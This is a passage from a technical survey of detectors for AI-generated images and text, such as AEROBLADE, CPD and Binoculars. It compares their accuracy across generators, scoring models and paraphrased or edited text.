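The published classifiers had therefore learned to recognise file formats. This would also explain the StyleGAN result, since a detector of JPEG compression works equally well whichever model made the uncompressed images. A classifier trained on images in the same file format might still find a difference in reconstruction error between real and generated images.

### AEROBLADE: using only the autoencoder

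Ricker and colleagues' own detector, AEROBLADE, leaves out the noise. It passes an image through the encoder E and decoder D of a latent diffusion model and measures the distance d between input and output:

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x))).

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder should reconstruct the images it generated with smaller errors than photographs. Its encoder reduces the 196,608 colour values of a 256 × 256 image to 4,096 numbers, called a latent. A photograph usually contains detail that so few numbers can't hold, and the decoder replaces it with something plausible. A generated image came out of the decoder, so at least one latent reproduces it almost exactly, and the encoder only has to produce a latent close to that one.

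LPIPS measures the distance between an image and its reconstruction by feeding both to a network trained to classify photographs and comparing the network's internal activations. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, standard LPIPS had an average precision of 0.957, compared with 0.571 for the squared difference between pixels. Average precision is the share of flagged images that are generated, averaged over all levels of recall. With equal numbers of photographs and generated images, random guessing would score 0.5.

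The detector's user rarely knows which model made an image, so AEROBLADE tries several autoencoders and keeps the lowest error. Ricker and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, and 1,000 images from each of seven generators. The table shows average precision for four of the generators, with the LPIPS layer that worked best.

| Autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5.1 |
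|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.991 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.924 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.997 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.552 | 0.623 | 0.999 | 0.858 |
| Lowest error of the three | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

Using the lowest reconstruction error across several autoencoders, AEROBLADE detected between 96% and 99.9% of each generator's images at a 5% false-positive rate. Midjourney's autoencoder isn't public, but Stable Diffusion 2's gave the lowest error on more than 99% of Midjourney's images, so the two autoencoders are probably similar.

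File formats can't explain the pattern in the table, though they may have made detection easier here too, because many photographs on the web are JPEGs. The photographs were the same in every test, and the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 went from easy to detect to nearly undetectable when only the autoencoder changed. Comparing errors across autoencoders also distinguished between generators, since the matching autoencoder had the lowest error for every image from Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky.

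Ricker and colleagues also tried adding back some of the noising and denoising steps. One or two steps made almost no difference, and more made detection worse. The longest version used all 50 steps and rebuilt images in the same way as DIRE. These computationally intensive steps seem to hurt detection, at least when the detector has no trained classifier.

### Smooth photographs

A photograph of a clear sky has little detail for the encoder to lose, so the autoencoder can rebuild it almost as well as it rebuilds a generated image. Ricker and colleagues measured reconstruction error on patches of 128 × 128 pixels, using compressed file size as a measure of complexity. The error rose with complexity much more in photographs than in generated images, so the two kinds of image differed most in complex patches.

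A low reconstruction error may mean that a model made the image or that the image is simple, just as predictable human writing can pass a likelihood threshold meant to identify model output. Ricker and colleagues accept that AEROBLADE will have trouble with generated logos and similar graphics, which they consider less harmful than realistic scenes. Flagging a plain photograph by mistake may matter more, at least to the photographer.

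Mapping the error across an image can also help locate generated regions. When Ricker and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to fill in a rectangle within a real photograph, the rectangle showed up as a patch of unusually low error, most clearly where the surroundings were complex. A map also lets a person check whether a low score comes from an empty background.

### LaRE²: one denoising step

Luo, Du and colleagues (2024), in *LaRE²*, wanted to keep the diffusion model but avoid DIRE's many steps, which took more than two seconds per image. Their shortcut uses a property of the noising process. A program can jump straight to any noise level t by mixing the latent z with random noise ε:

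zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ᾱₜ is a fixed number that shrinks as t grows. The network then predicts the noise once, and the latent reconstruction error is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction:

LaRE = E[(ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t))²].

Luo and colleagues average this error over four random draws of noise. The result is a small grid of errors, one for each number in the latent, and is about eight times faster to compute than DIRE.

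The network was trained to minimise this squared difference. LaRE is therefore the image score closest to a language model's log-likelihood, because both measure how well a model performs its training task on an item. In a comparison of 1,000 photographs with 1,000 images from a latent diffusion model, the photographs consistently had the higher average error. As with AEROBLADE, detailed regions had higher errors than smooth ones.

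Reconstruction error is a weak signal on its own. Luo and colleagues trained classifiers on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and tested them on images from all eight generators in GenImage, a benchmark of about 2.7 million images.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| The error grid only | 66.2% | 0.683 |
| The image only | 73.1% | 0.923 |
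| Both, with the errors guiding attention to parts of the image | 84.5% | 0.995 |

The last row is the full detector, LaRE². An ordinary image classifier does better than the error alone, and the error mostly helps the classifier focus on the relevant parts of the image. When Luo and colleagues trained on each of the eight generators in turn, LaRE² averaged 79.1% accuracy, against 67.2% for their own run of DIRE. GenImage takes its photographs from ImageNet, which distributes them as JPEGs, so differences in format may have affected both figures.

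### Rebuilding the image twice

As generators improve, their output gets closer to real photographs, and the gap in reconstruction error should shrink. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, try to recover the gap by rebuilding the image a second time. They write a reconstruction as

R(x) = Π(x) + δ(x),

where Π(x) is the closest image the model could have generated, and δ(x) is a disturbance that the rebuilding process adds. For an image the model did generate, Π(x) is x itself, so the error is |δ(x)|. For a photograph it is |x − Π(x) − δ(x)|. If the model is good, x − Π(x) is small and the disturbance hides it.

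The method therefore rebuilds x to get x′, rebuilds x′ to get x″, and subtracts the second error from the first:

Δ²(x) = |x − x′| − |x′ − x″|.

The model produced the rebuilt image x′, so the error from rebuilding x′ should be pure disturbance. Since x′ looks much like x, the two disturbances should be similar and mostly cancel. The next table shows this for one pixel, using made-up brightness values. The photograph is 2 units from the nearest image the model could generate, and rebuilding darkens it by another 10. The generated image is harder to rebuild, and each pass darkens it by 14.

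| | Photograph | Generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the first reconstruction | 12 | 14 |
| Error of the second reconstruction | 10 | 14 |
| Difference | 2 | 0 |

The generated image would rank as more like a photograph by the first error alone, but the difference puts the two in the right order. If rebuilding had brightened the photograph's pixel by 10 instead, the difference would have been −2, so the sign can vary across an image. Qi and colleagues give the map of differences to one classifier and the map of first errors to another, and accept an image as real only if both do.

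The cancellation requires similar images to get similar disturbances. Qi and colleagues describe the disturbance as random, but their rebuilding process is deterministic, which makes this more plausible. A bigger weakness is that the derivation covers only images from the model that does the rebuilding. Images from other generators also have a gap between x and Π(x), and the algebra does not show that this gap is smaller than it is for photographs.

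The method helped most when the generators differed. Trained on 40,000 photographs and 40,000 ADM images, and using ADM models to rebuild images, it matched DIRE at 99.4% accuracy. Trained on 10,000 photographs and 10,000 images from Kandinsky 3, it averaged 94.6% over a range of test sets, about 1.6 percentage points above DIRE's 93.0%. The gains of 20% to 30% that Qi and colleagues report are reductions in the number of mistakes rather than increases in accuracy.

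The combined method's advantage over DIRE was larger when the training data was cut to a tenth. With that smaller training set, DIRE scored 67.5% and the combined method 83.0% on bedroom images from PNDM, a diffusion model that the classifiers hadn't seen. The combined method takes 2.46 seconds per image, compared with 1.35 for DIRE.

These tests repeated the early problem with file formats, because the photographs were JPEGs and the generated images were PNGs. Qi and colleagues checked its effect by retraining their detector on PNG files only. On test images from five recent text-to-image models, accuracy was about 94%, compared with almost 100% in the main tests. They conclude that the method doesn't depend on format. The retrained detector does find something other than format, but the drop in accuracy suggests that format contributed to the main result, although the retraining also used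 different photographs. When they compressed all the test images to JPEG at quality 75, accuracy fell to 83% for the detector trained on Kandinsky 3 and 75% for the one trained on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. They didn't retrain DIRE on PNG files, so the advantage of the second reconstruction might be smaller or larger without the difference in format.

### Generators without a matching autoencoder

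Published results for detectors tested on generators they weren't trained on are hard to reconcile. The table gives average accuracy, where 50% is chance. Chu, Xu and colleagues (*FIRE*, 2024) and Qi and colleagues both trained DIRE on LAION photographs and Kandinsky 3 images. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests, one on large images and one on images from newer generators.

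| Tests | Generators | Image size in pixels | DIRE | AEROBLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | DALL·E 3, Kandinsky 3, Midjourney, SDXL, Vega | 256 | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| Qi and colleagues | Kandinsky 3, SDXL, Vega, Playground v2.5, Stable Cascade | 256 | 99.8% | 55.6% |
| Yao and colleagues, large images | Eight generators and three social media collections | 1,024 | 76.4% | 83.5% |
| Yao and colleagues, newer generators | Three versions of Flux, GPT-4o, Nano Banana and three others | 512 | 73.4% | 62.5% |

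The strangest results are in the first two rows, where DIRE was at chance in one study and almost perfect in the other. The studies had three of their five generators in common, and their training sets had the same size and sources. In Chu and colleagues' tests, DIRE failed even on Kandinsky 3, which it had been trained to detect.

File format is one likely cause. Chu and colleagues randomly altered their training images, including by JPEG compression, which makes format a less reliable clue. But format probably isn't the whole explanation, because Qi and colleagues' own detector still reached 94% without any difference in format.

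A simpler explanation for AEROBLADE's low score in the second row is its threshold, which Qi and colleagues set at the 95th percentile of its scores on the training images. This put 95% of those images on the same side of the threshold. If half of them were photographs and half were generated, accuracy on similar data couldn't exceed about 55%, however well the scores separated the two kinds.

Image size probably also matters. AEROBLADE measures the loss of fine detail, and shrinking an image to 256 pixels removes much of that detail. The resized image is also no longer what the decoder produced. Ricker and colleagues avoided resizing so as not to distort their results, and AEROBLADE did best in the one set of tests here that used unresized crops. It scored 99.4% on DALL·E 3 and 91.5% on Midjourney 6 in those tests, so a detector can sometimes work without the generator's own autoencoder.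 But it scored 47.8% on SDXL, which has a newly trained autoencoder.

Both methods did better than chance on the newer generators, but not well enough to rely on. DIRE was 77% accurate on GPT-4o's images and 73% accurate on those from Nano Banana, Google's image model. AEROBLADE was 69% and 57% accurate. Two detectors that don't reconstruct the image were tested on the same eight generators. A classifier that uses features from CLIP, a general model of images and text, averaged 88%, and Yao and colleagues' own detector averaged 94%.

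A model can even reconstruct images from an unfamiliar generator less exactly than it reconstructs photographs. Kang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images*, give examples of Stable Diffusion 1 doing this with images from ADM and BigGAN. They also trained DIRE on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its accuracy was close to 100% on images from that model, version 1.5 and Wukong, but between 50% and 59% on the other five generators in GenImage.

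A badly placed threshold accounts for part of this. On GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, accuracy was 59% but AUROC was 0.90, so the scores separated real from generated images fairly well. On BigGAN, AUROC was only 0.61, so no threshold would have made the detector accurate.

Two groups have changed what the model has to rebuild. Chu and colleagues noticed that autoencoders have the most trouble with medium-fine detail in photographs. Their detector, FIRE, removes that detail, rebuilds both the original and the altered image, and compares the errors, which should differ more for a photograph than for a generated image. FIRE averaged 73% accuracy on the five generators in the first row of the table, far above DIRE and AEROBLADE in the same tests, but it still misclassified more than one image in four.

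Kang and colleagues have one model write a caption and another partly regenerate the image to fit it. A short caption leaves out much of what is in a photograph, so a photograph should change more than a generated image. A classifier that received these changes along with the image averaged 93% on GenImage and scored 92% on BigGAN. It averaged 71% on a second benchmark of mostly older generators.

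In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) found that deliberate changes too small to see can make autoencoder-based detectors mistake generated images for photographs.

Detecting generated images resembles detecting generated text in two ways. The distance between the original and the rebuilt image plays the role that probability plays for text, and it needs a similar correction for images that any model could reconstruct easily. Detection also depends on having a model related to the one that made the image. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder works on Midjourney's images because the two systems seem to share a component, much as a scoring model works best on text from a similar language model.

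## Scoring text from models the detector has never seen

When the source model is unknown or its probabilities are private, a detector has to score the text with a substitute model. Tests from 2023 suggested that this reduces accuracy only slightly, but in newer tests the standard detectors often rank human writing as more machine-like than the output of some models.

### Small models as substitutes

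DetectGPT does worse when the scoring model is not the model that wrote the text. Mitchell and colleagues tested all nine pairings of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J as source and scoring model. Averaged over the three source models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B did better as scoring models than the larger GPT-J.

*Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2024), the published version of their 2023 study, compared 23 scoring models on text from 16 source models. The human texts were stories and Wikipedia paragraphs, and each source model continued their first 20 tokens. The table shows the AUROC of DetectGPT's curvature score computed with four sizes of OPT, an open model family.

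| Source model | OPT-6.7B | OPT-1.3B | OPT-350M | OPT-125M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ChatGPT | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| OPT-125M | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The smallest OPT model did far better than the largest, and also beat a classifier that OpenAI trained for the task, which averaged 0.77. Mireshghallah and colleagues explain this by how closely a model fits human writing. A large model gives human text high likelihood and curvature, and gives lower values to text from smaller models. A small model fits human text less closely, and gives text from larger models values similar to those it gives its own. Tests with partly trained versions of Pythia, another open family, support this explanation. At all three sizes tested, the fully trained version was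 the worst at detection, so how closely a model fits human text seems to matter as well as its number of parameters.

However, the advantage of small models depends on the detection score. With plain log-likelihood, OPT-6.7B and OPT-125M both had an AUROC of 0.94 on text from GPT-4 and from ChatGPT. OPT-125M had a better average with that score mostly because it did better on text from small models, which few people would need to detect today.

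Bao and colleagues expected substitute models to work because language models all learn from large amounts of human writing and so share many features. Scoring with GPT-Neo-2.7B instead of the source model, on text from four other open models, lowered DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85, but Fast-DetectGPT's only from 0.99 to 0.96. Fast-DetectGPT also used substitutes on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, where its AUROC averaged 0.93.

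### Below chance on newer models

Tang and colleagues tested these detectors again in November 2026, on three benchmarks of unedited text:

- GEN has text from eight open models released in 2024 and 2025, including Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.
- DetectRL-X has text from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max.
- HART has text from six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

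The detectors scored text with Falcon-7B, and Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT also used its instruction-tuned version. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then recall at a 5% false-positive rate. NTS, a recent detector, measures how much a text's log-likelihood changes with the scoring model's temperature. CPD is Tang and colleagues' own method.

| Detector | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
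| Log-likelihood | 0.430, 8.7% | 0.555, 8.7% | 0.758, 15.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.464, 23.8% | 0.684, 9.2% | 0.911, 85.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.470, 26.5% | 0.694, 15.7% | 0.908, 84.3% |
| NTS | 0.678, 33.6% | 0.727, 19.9% | 0.933, 82.2% |
| CPD | 0.942, 80.3% | 0.919, 65.6% | 0.983, 93.0% |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT still work well on HART but do worse than chance on GEN. Different source models alone can't explain such differences, because GPT-4o wrote part of both HART and DetectRL-X. The prompts and kinds of writing also differ.

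An AUROC just below 0.5 looks like random guessing, but the results for the individual models in GEN are far from random.

| Source model | Log-likelihood | Binoculars | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.380 | 0.294 | 0.962 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.413 | 0.275 | 0.970 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.300 | 0.287 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.642 | 0.677 | 0.950 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.028 | 0.241 | 0.784 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.783 | 0.861 | 0.964 |
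| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.487 | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.532 | 0.578 | 0.968 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, log-likelihood has an AUROC of 0.028, so the human text is more predictable to Falcon in about 97% of pairs. The score separates human and model text well but in the wrong direction, as Binoculars does at a high sampling temperature, where its AUROC is 0.02. Flagging unpredictable text instead would raise the AUROC to 0.972 on this model but lower it from 0.783 to 0.217 on GPT-OSS-120B. An overall AUROC near 0.5 can therefore mean that a score carries no information, or that it separates human and model text in opposite directions for different models.

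A user who doesn't know the source model can't tell whether to flag unusually predictable or unusually unpredictable text. At a 5% false-positive rate, log-likelihood catches 36% of GPT-OSS-120B's texts and none of GPT-OSS-20B's. Adding a second threshold for unusually unpredictable text, which Dubois and colleagues suggested for high sampling temperatures, might catch GPT-OSS-20B's texts. It would also flag unusual human writing, and would do little to detect models whose text is about as predictable as human writing.

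Mireshghallah and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully account for this failure, because none of the eight source models is smaller than Falcon-7B. Still, the smaller model was harder for Binoculars to detect in three of the four families. Tang and colleagues don't explain why the order is reversed for the two GPT-OSS models.

### Context Perturbation Discrepancy

CPD, short for Context Perturbation Discrepancy, is the score mentioned earlier that alters a passage's context instead of its wording. Falcon-7B's prediction for each token is pₜ with all the preceding text and qₜ with only the last k tokens. Restoring the missing context changes the log-probability of a token v by

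Δₜ(v) = log [pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)].

A large gain says little on its own. After "She made a cup of", almost any drink is far more probable than it would be after "of" alone, whoever is writing. CPD therefore subtracts the gain that the scoring model expects on average,

μₜ = Σᵥ pₜ(v) Δₜ(v) = KL(pₜ‖qₜ),

and adds up the differences over the passage. It then divides by the standard deviation that the sum would have if each token came independently from pₜ:

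CPD(x) = Σₜ [Δₜ(xₜ) − μₜ] / √(Σₜ Varₜ), where Varₜ = Σᵥ pₜ(v) Δₜ(v)² − μₜ².

Here is the calculation for one position, with made-up probabilities for the short context. The expected gain is 6.1. The last column shows what Fast-DetectGPT would add to its numerator for the same token if one model were used for both sampling and scoring.

| Token | Probability after "She made a cup of" | Probability after "of" | Gain | Gain minus expected gain | Fast-DetectGPT |
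|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.6 | 0.001 | 6.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.001 | 5.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| cocoa | 0.09 | 0.0002 | 6.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| soup | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 3.0 | −3.1 | −3.7 |

Both scores count "soup" as evidence of a human author. Fast-DetectGPT also counts "cocoa" as evidence of a human author because it is an unlikely choice, but CPD scores it as neutral because the word is rare to begin with and the context raises its probability about as much as expected.

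If a source picks tokens with probabilities rₜ(v), its average contribution at a position is

Σᵥ [rₜ(v) − pₜ(v)] log [pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)].

This is zero if the source matches the scoring model, and positive if the source shifts probability towards tokens that gain more from the earlier context. As with Fast-DetectGPT, human text should score near zero under a base model. On GEN, human text averaged 0.06 and machine text averaged 4.57. The formula implies that CPD will detect this shift if recent models make it, but doesn't explain why they would.

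### What the second prediction adds

The difference that CPD computes for each token splits into two parts:

Δₜ(x) − μₜ = [log pₜ(x) − E log pₜ] − [log qₜ(x) − E log qₜ],

where E is an average over tokens drawn from pₜ. The first bracket is the single-model Fast-DetectGPT numerator. The second measures whether the token is more common after the short context than the scoring model expected. Tang and colleagues tested the parts separately, averaging over the tokens of each text. The table shows AUROC.

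| Score | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bracket only | 0.421 | 0.722 | 0.879 |
| Second bracket only, sign reversed | 0.928 | 0.719 | 0.654 |
| Both, with the preceding token as short context | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.983 |
| Both, with one fixed distribution in place of qₜ | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.975 |

On GEN, nearly all the information is in the second bracket. Combining the two brackets also removes variation they share, so scores vary less within each group.

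For the last row, Tang and colleagues replaced qₜ with Falcon's predictions averaged over many positions, which roughly show how common each token is. This version does almost as well without any short context. Most of CPD's advantage over Fast-DetectGPT therefore seems to come from correcting for common tokens, with a smaller contribution from the preceding word. The result also suggests why likelihood fails on GEN. The machine texts there use less common tokens than Falcon predicts, so they look human to a detector that treats predictability as a sign of machine text.

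If the expected gain is not subtracted, but the sum is still divided by the standard deviation, AUROC falls by 33 to 36 percentage points, to between 0.58 and 0.66. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of subtracting, because raw gains are positive on average, so their sum divided by the standard deviation grows with the length of the text. When Tang and colleagues compared simple averages per token, subtracting the expected gain added 15 to 27 points. Dividing by the square root of the number of tokens instead of the standard deviation changed AUROC by less than 0.1 points.

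Across the three benchmarks, CPD averaged an AUROC of 0.948 and a recall of 79.6% at a 5% false-positive rate. The best of the seven other detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.779 and a recall of 46.9%. CPD's threshold also transferred better. When thresholds were set to give a 5% false-positive rate on separate GEN texts, CPD wrongly flagged 7% of the human texts in DetectRL-X, compared with 30% for Binoculars and 25% for Fast-DetectGPT.

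GPT-OSS-20B remained hard to detect. CPD caught only 37% of its texts and NTS caught 60%, whereas CPD caught 86% of GPT-OSS-120B's texts. CPD also needs fairly long passages. When Tang and colleagues cut texts to their first 64 tokens, average recall was 40%, compared with 80% at 256 tokens. CPD was less reliable outside English, and the English threshold flagged 12% of human-written Spanish texts.

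### Does a newer scoring model help?

Falcon-7B dates from 2023, so part of the failure on GEN could come from using an old model to score newer text. Tang and colleagues repeated the GEN test with Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024. Log-likelihood's AUROC rose from 0.430 to 0.539, and single-model Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 0.428 to 0.465. Both remained close to chance, although Llama models had written a quarter of the machine texts. CPD's AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.870.

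*SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) compared scoring models on two other benchmarks, RAID and EvoBench. The table gives the average AUROC over the two, then the average recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Scoring model | Log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B (2023) | 0.74, 18.5% | 0.84, 44.7% | 0.86, 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 0.75, 22.2% | 0.87, 58.9% | 0.88, 63.5% |
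| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 0.80, 28.7% | 0.70, 27.5% | 0.73, 35.3% |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did slightly better with Llama but much worse with Qwen3, the newest model. Jiang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's training for reasoning and instruction following changed the likelihood patterns these detectors rely on.

Tang and colleagues' results with Falcon support this. Switching from the base version to the instruction-tuned version of the same age and size lowered CPD's AUROC on GEN from 0.942 to 0.804. The average score of human texts rose from 0.06 to 1.49, while that of machine texts barely changed. Tuning makes a model's predictions less like human writing, so human text no longer scores near zero. For CPD and single-model Fast-DetectGPT, whether the scorer is a base model seems to matter more than when it was released.

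Jiang and colleagues' own detector, SPADE, does benefit from newer models. It learns two soft prompts, which are short sequences of vectors that go in front of a text in place of written instructions. Training makes machine text more probable after one prompt, c_AI, and human text more probable after the other, c_human, while the language model q itself stays unchanged. The score is

log q(x | c_AI) − log q(x | c_human),

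which approximates the likelihood ratio with a single model. On RAID and EvoBench, SPADE's average AUROC was 0.967 with Qwen3 and 0.919 with Falcon. It isn't zero-shot, because the prompts come from labelled human and machine texts, and it does worse on text from base models, which its training data didn't include.

A match between source and detector may matter even less when a model simply reads the text and gives a verdict. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 15 chat models to distinguish human texts from texts written by each of the 15. The models were not consistently better at judging their own output, and their accuracy depended mainly on how capable they were. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 99.2% of the time on average, while one 2024 Qwen model was right 48.5% of the time. The human texts came from a public benchmark, so newer models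 may have seen some of them in training.

### Adjusting the scoring model with retrieved text

Proxy alignment keeps the existing detectors but makes the scoring model's predictions more like the source model's. DALD, an earlier method, does this by fine-tuning the scoring model on the source model's output. *Glimpse* instead uses partial probabilities from the source model, but GPT-4's interface no longer returns these.

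Wong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *kNNProxy*, use retrieval instead. They collect text from the source model or a similar one, and run the scoring model over it. For each position they store the model's internal representation of the context, along with the token that came next. To score a new passage, the method repeats three steps at every token:

1. Find the k stored contexts closest to the current one.
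2. Let each of them vote for the token that followed it. A context at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ), where τ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.
3. Mix the resulting distribution with the scoring model's own prediction:

π̂ = λ · π_scorer + (1 − λ) · π_retrieved.

If the scoring model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, the retrieved contexts give it 0.9, and λ is 0.5, the adjusted probability is 0.75. Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT then uses the adjusted distribution.

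Wong and colleagues also derive a limit on the difference between the retrieved distribution and the source model's:

‖π_source − π_retrieved‖₁ ≤ L·r + V·√(log(2V/δ) / 2k′).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here r is the average distance to the retrieved contexts, k′ is their effective number, V is the size of the vocabulary, and L measures how fast the source's predictions change with the context. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 1,000 equally weighted contexts, the second term is over 4,000. Two distributions can differ by at most 2, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. The formula does show the trade-off between using only close contexts and using many of them. Wong and colleagues use this trade-off to set k, τ and λ separately for each token.

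The main tests used Mix8, a collection of texts from eight commercial models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The stored text was GPT-4's answers in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Binoculars used the same two Falcon models throughout, and its average AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.990. Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 0.893 to 0.954, but it also switched from GPT-J and GPT-Neo to the Falcon models, so retrieval may not account for all of its gain. Part of the improvement comes from a separate step that limits how far a single improbable token can lower the score. In a test of the components, retrieval raised AUROC from 0.810 to 0.911, and adding this limit raised it to 0.943.

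Mix8 is an easy benchmark for Binoculars, unlike GEN. Wong and colleagues ran a harder test on DetectRL, which includes paraphrased and deliberately altered texts. They stored text from one of the benchmark's four source models and tested on the other three. Alignment raised Binoculars' average F1 from 0.737 to 0.906. Text from Claude Instant was the hardest to detect, with F1 rising from 0.30–0.40 to 0.68–0.76 after alignment.

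The method needs neither human examples nor the source model's probabilities, but it needs a lot of suitable machine text. AUROC was 0.879 with 10,000 stored entries and 0.943 with the full six million. Average AUROC over five commercial source models was 0.953 with stored text from GPT-4 and 0.897 with stored text from Claude. GPT-4 text worked better than Claude text even for detecting Claude 3 models, so model family alone doesn't determine which stored text works best. As in the other comparisons, a newer scoring model didn't help. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.913, below GPT-Neo-2.7B at 0.941 and Falcon-7B-Instruct at 0.953.

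## Paraphrased and edited text

The tests on unfamiliar models used unedited model output. But people often revise what a chatbot gives them, have a second model reword it, or write a draft themselves and ask a model to polish it. The finished text then has more than one writer, and a detector's result depends on which one it is meant to identify.

### What rewording does to a likelihood score

A likelihood score adds up evidence from individual token choices. Rewording replaces some of the source model's choices with those of another writer or model. In the toy passage used earlier for Fast-DetectGPT, a model that always picks the most likely of three tokens scores +6.3 over 100 tokens, and a person who often picks less likely ones scores −4.5. If the person replaces 25 of the model's tokens with their own choices, the score falls to about +3.6. If a second model that also always picks the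 most likely token replaces those 25 tokens instead, the score stays at +6.3.

If the person replaces half of the model's tokens, the score is about +0.9. It is the same if the model replaces half of the tokens in the person's draft. The score depends on the mix of human and model choices in the finished text, so it can't show who wrote the first version. This calculation ignores how each new word changes the context the scoring model uses to predict later words.

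| Change | Who chose the final words | Likely effect on a likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Random word replacement in machine text | The source model, apart from scattered substitutes | Falls, because the substitutes often fit their context badly |
| Paraphrase of machine text by another model | Mostly the second model | Depends on how predictable the second model's wording is |
| Human revision of machine text | The source model, except where the person made changes | Falls as the person changes more |
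| AI polishing of a human draft | The person and the model | Rises as the model changes more |

### DetectGPT and RAID

Mitchell and colleagues simulated human revision of model-written news articles by masking random five-word spans and having T5-3B fill them in. DetectGPT kept an AUROC above 0.8 even with nearly a quarter of the text replaced, and it was the most accurate method at every level of revision.

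This test resembles random replacement more than human revision, because people revise the sentences they dislike and word them differently than T5 does. DetectGPT also uses T5 to generate the altered versions it compares against, so the revised articles had already gone through much the same process. That probably made them harder for DetectGPT to identify than articles with the same amount of ordinary editing.

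In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared many more detectors and kinds of change. Their benchmark has over six million generated texts from 11 models, in eight kinds of writing. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human texts and measured how many machine texts it caught. The table shows results for six of the 12 detectors. The paraphrases came from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, and the synonyms from BERT.

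| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Misspellings | Deleted articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% | 59.8% | 52.1% |
| OpenAI's larger GPT-2 classifier | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 39.5% | 33.2% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 65.1% | 61.0% |
| Originality.AI | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 78.6% | 71.4% |

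Paraphrasing made almost no difference to Binoculars, while replacing some words with synonyms cut its recall nearly in half. This fits the toy calculation, since a paraphrased passage is still model-generated, but a synonym inserted into a finished sentence is often a word that neither a model nor a person would have used there.

OpenAI's classifier detected *more* machine-generated texts after either change. Dugan and colleagues note that GPT-2, T5, BERT and the classifier's base model date from the same period and were trained on similar data. The changes may therefore have made newer models' text more like the GPT-2 output the classifier was trained on. RADAR's training included altered text, and its results varied by less than four percentage points across the changes in the table.

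Generation settings affected detection as much as rewording did. A repetition penalty lowered accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. On news, Binoculars detected all of the GPT-4 texts generated by always choosing the most likely token, but only 0.1% of the Mistral texts generated with random sampling and a repetition penalty. All of RAID's source models date from 2023 or earlier, so the benchmark is now mainly useful for comparing the effects of different kinds of change.

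### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Several studies in 2023 found that paraphrasing machine-written text sharply lowers the accuracy of most detectors. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposes a defense that depends less on exact wording. The company that runs a model stores every text the model generates. To check a passage, someone submits it to the company, which searches the stored texts for one with approximately the same content. The search can use BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, and usually the names, figures and technical terms, so the search should still find the original text.

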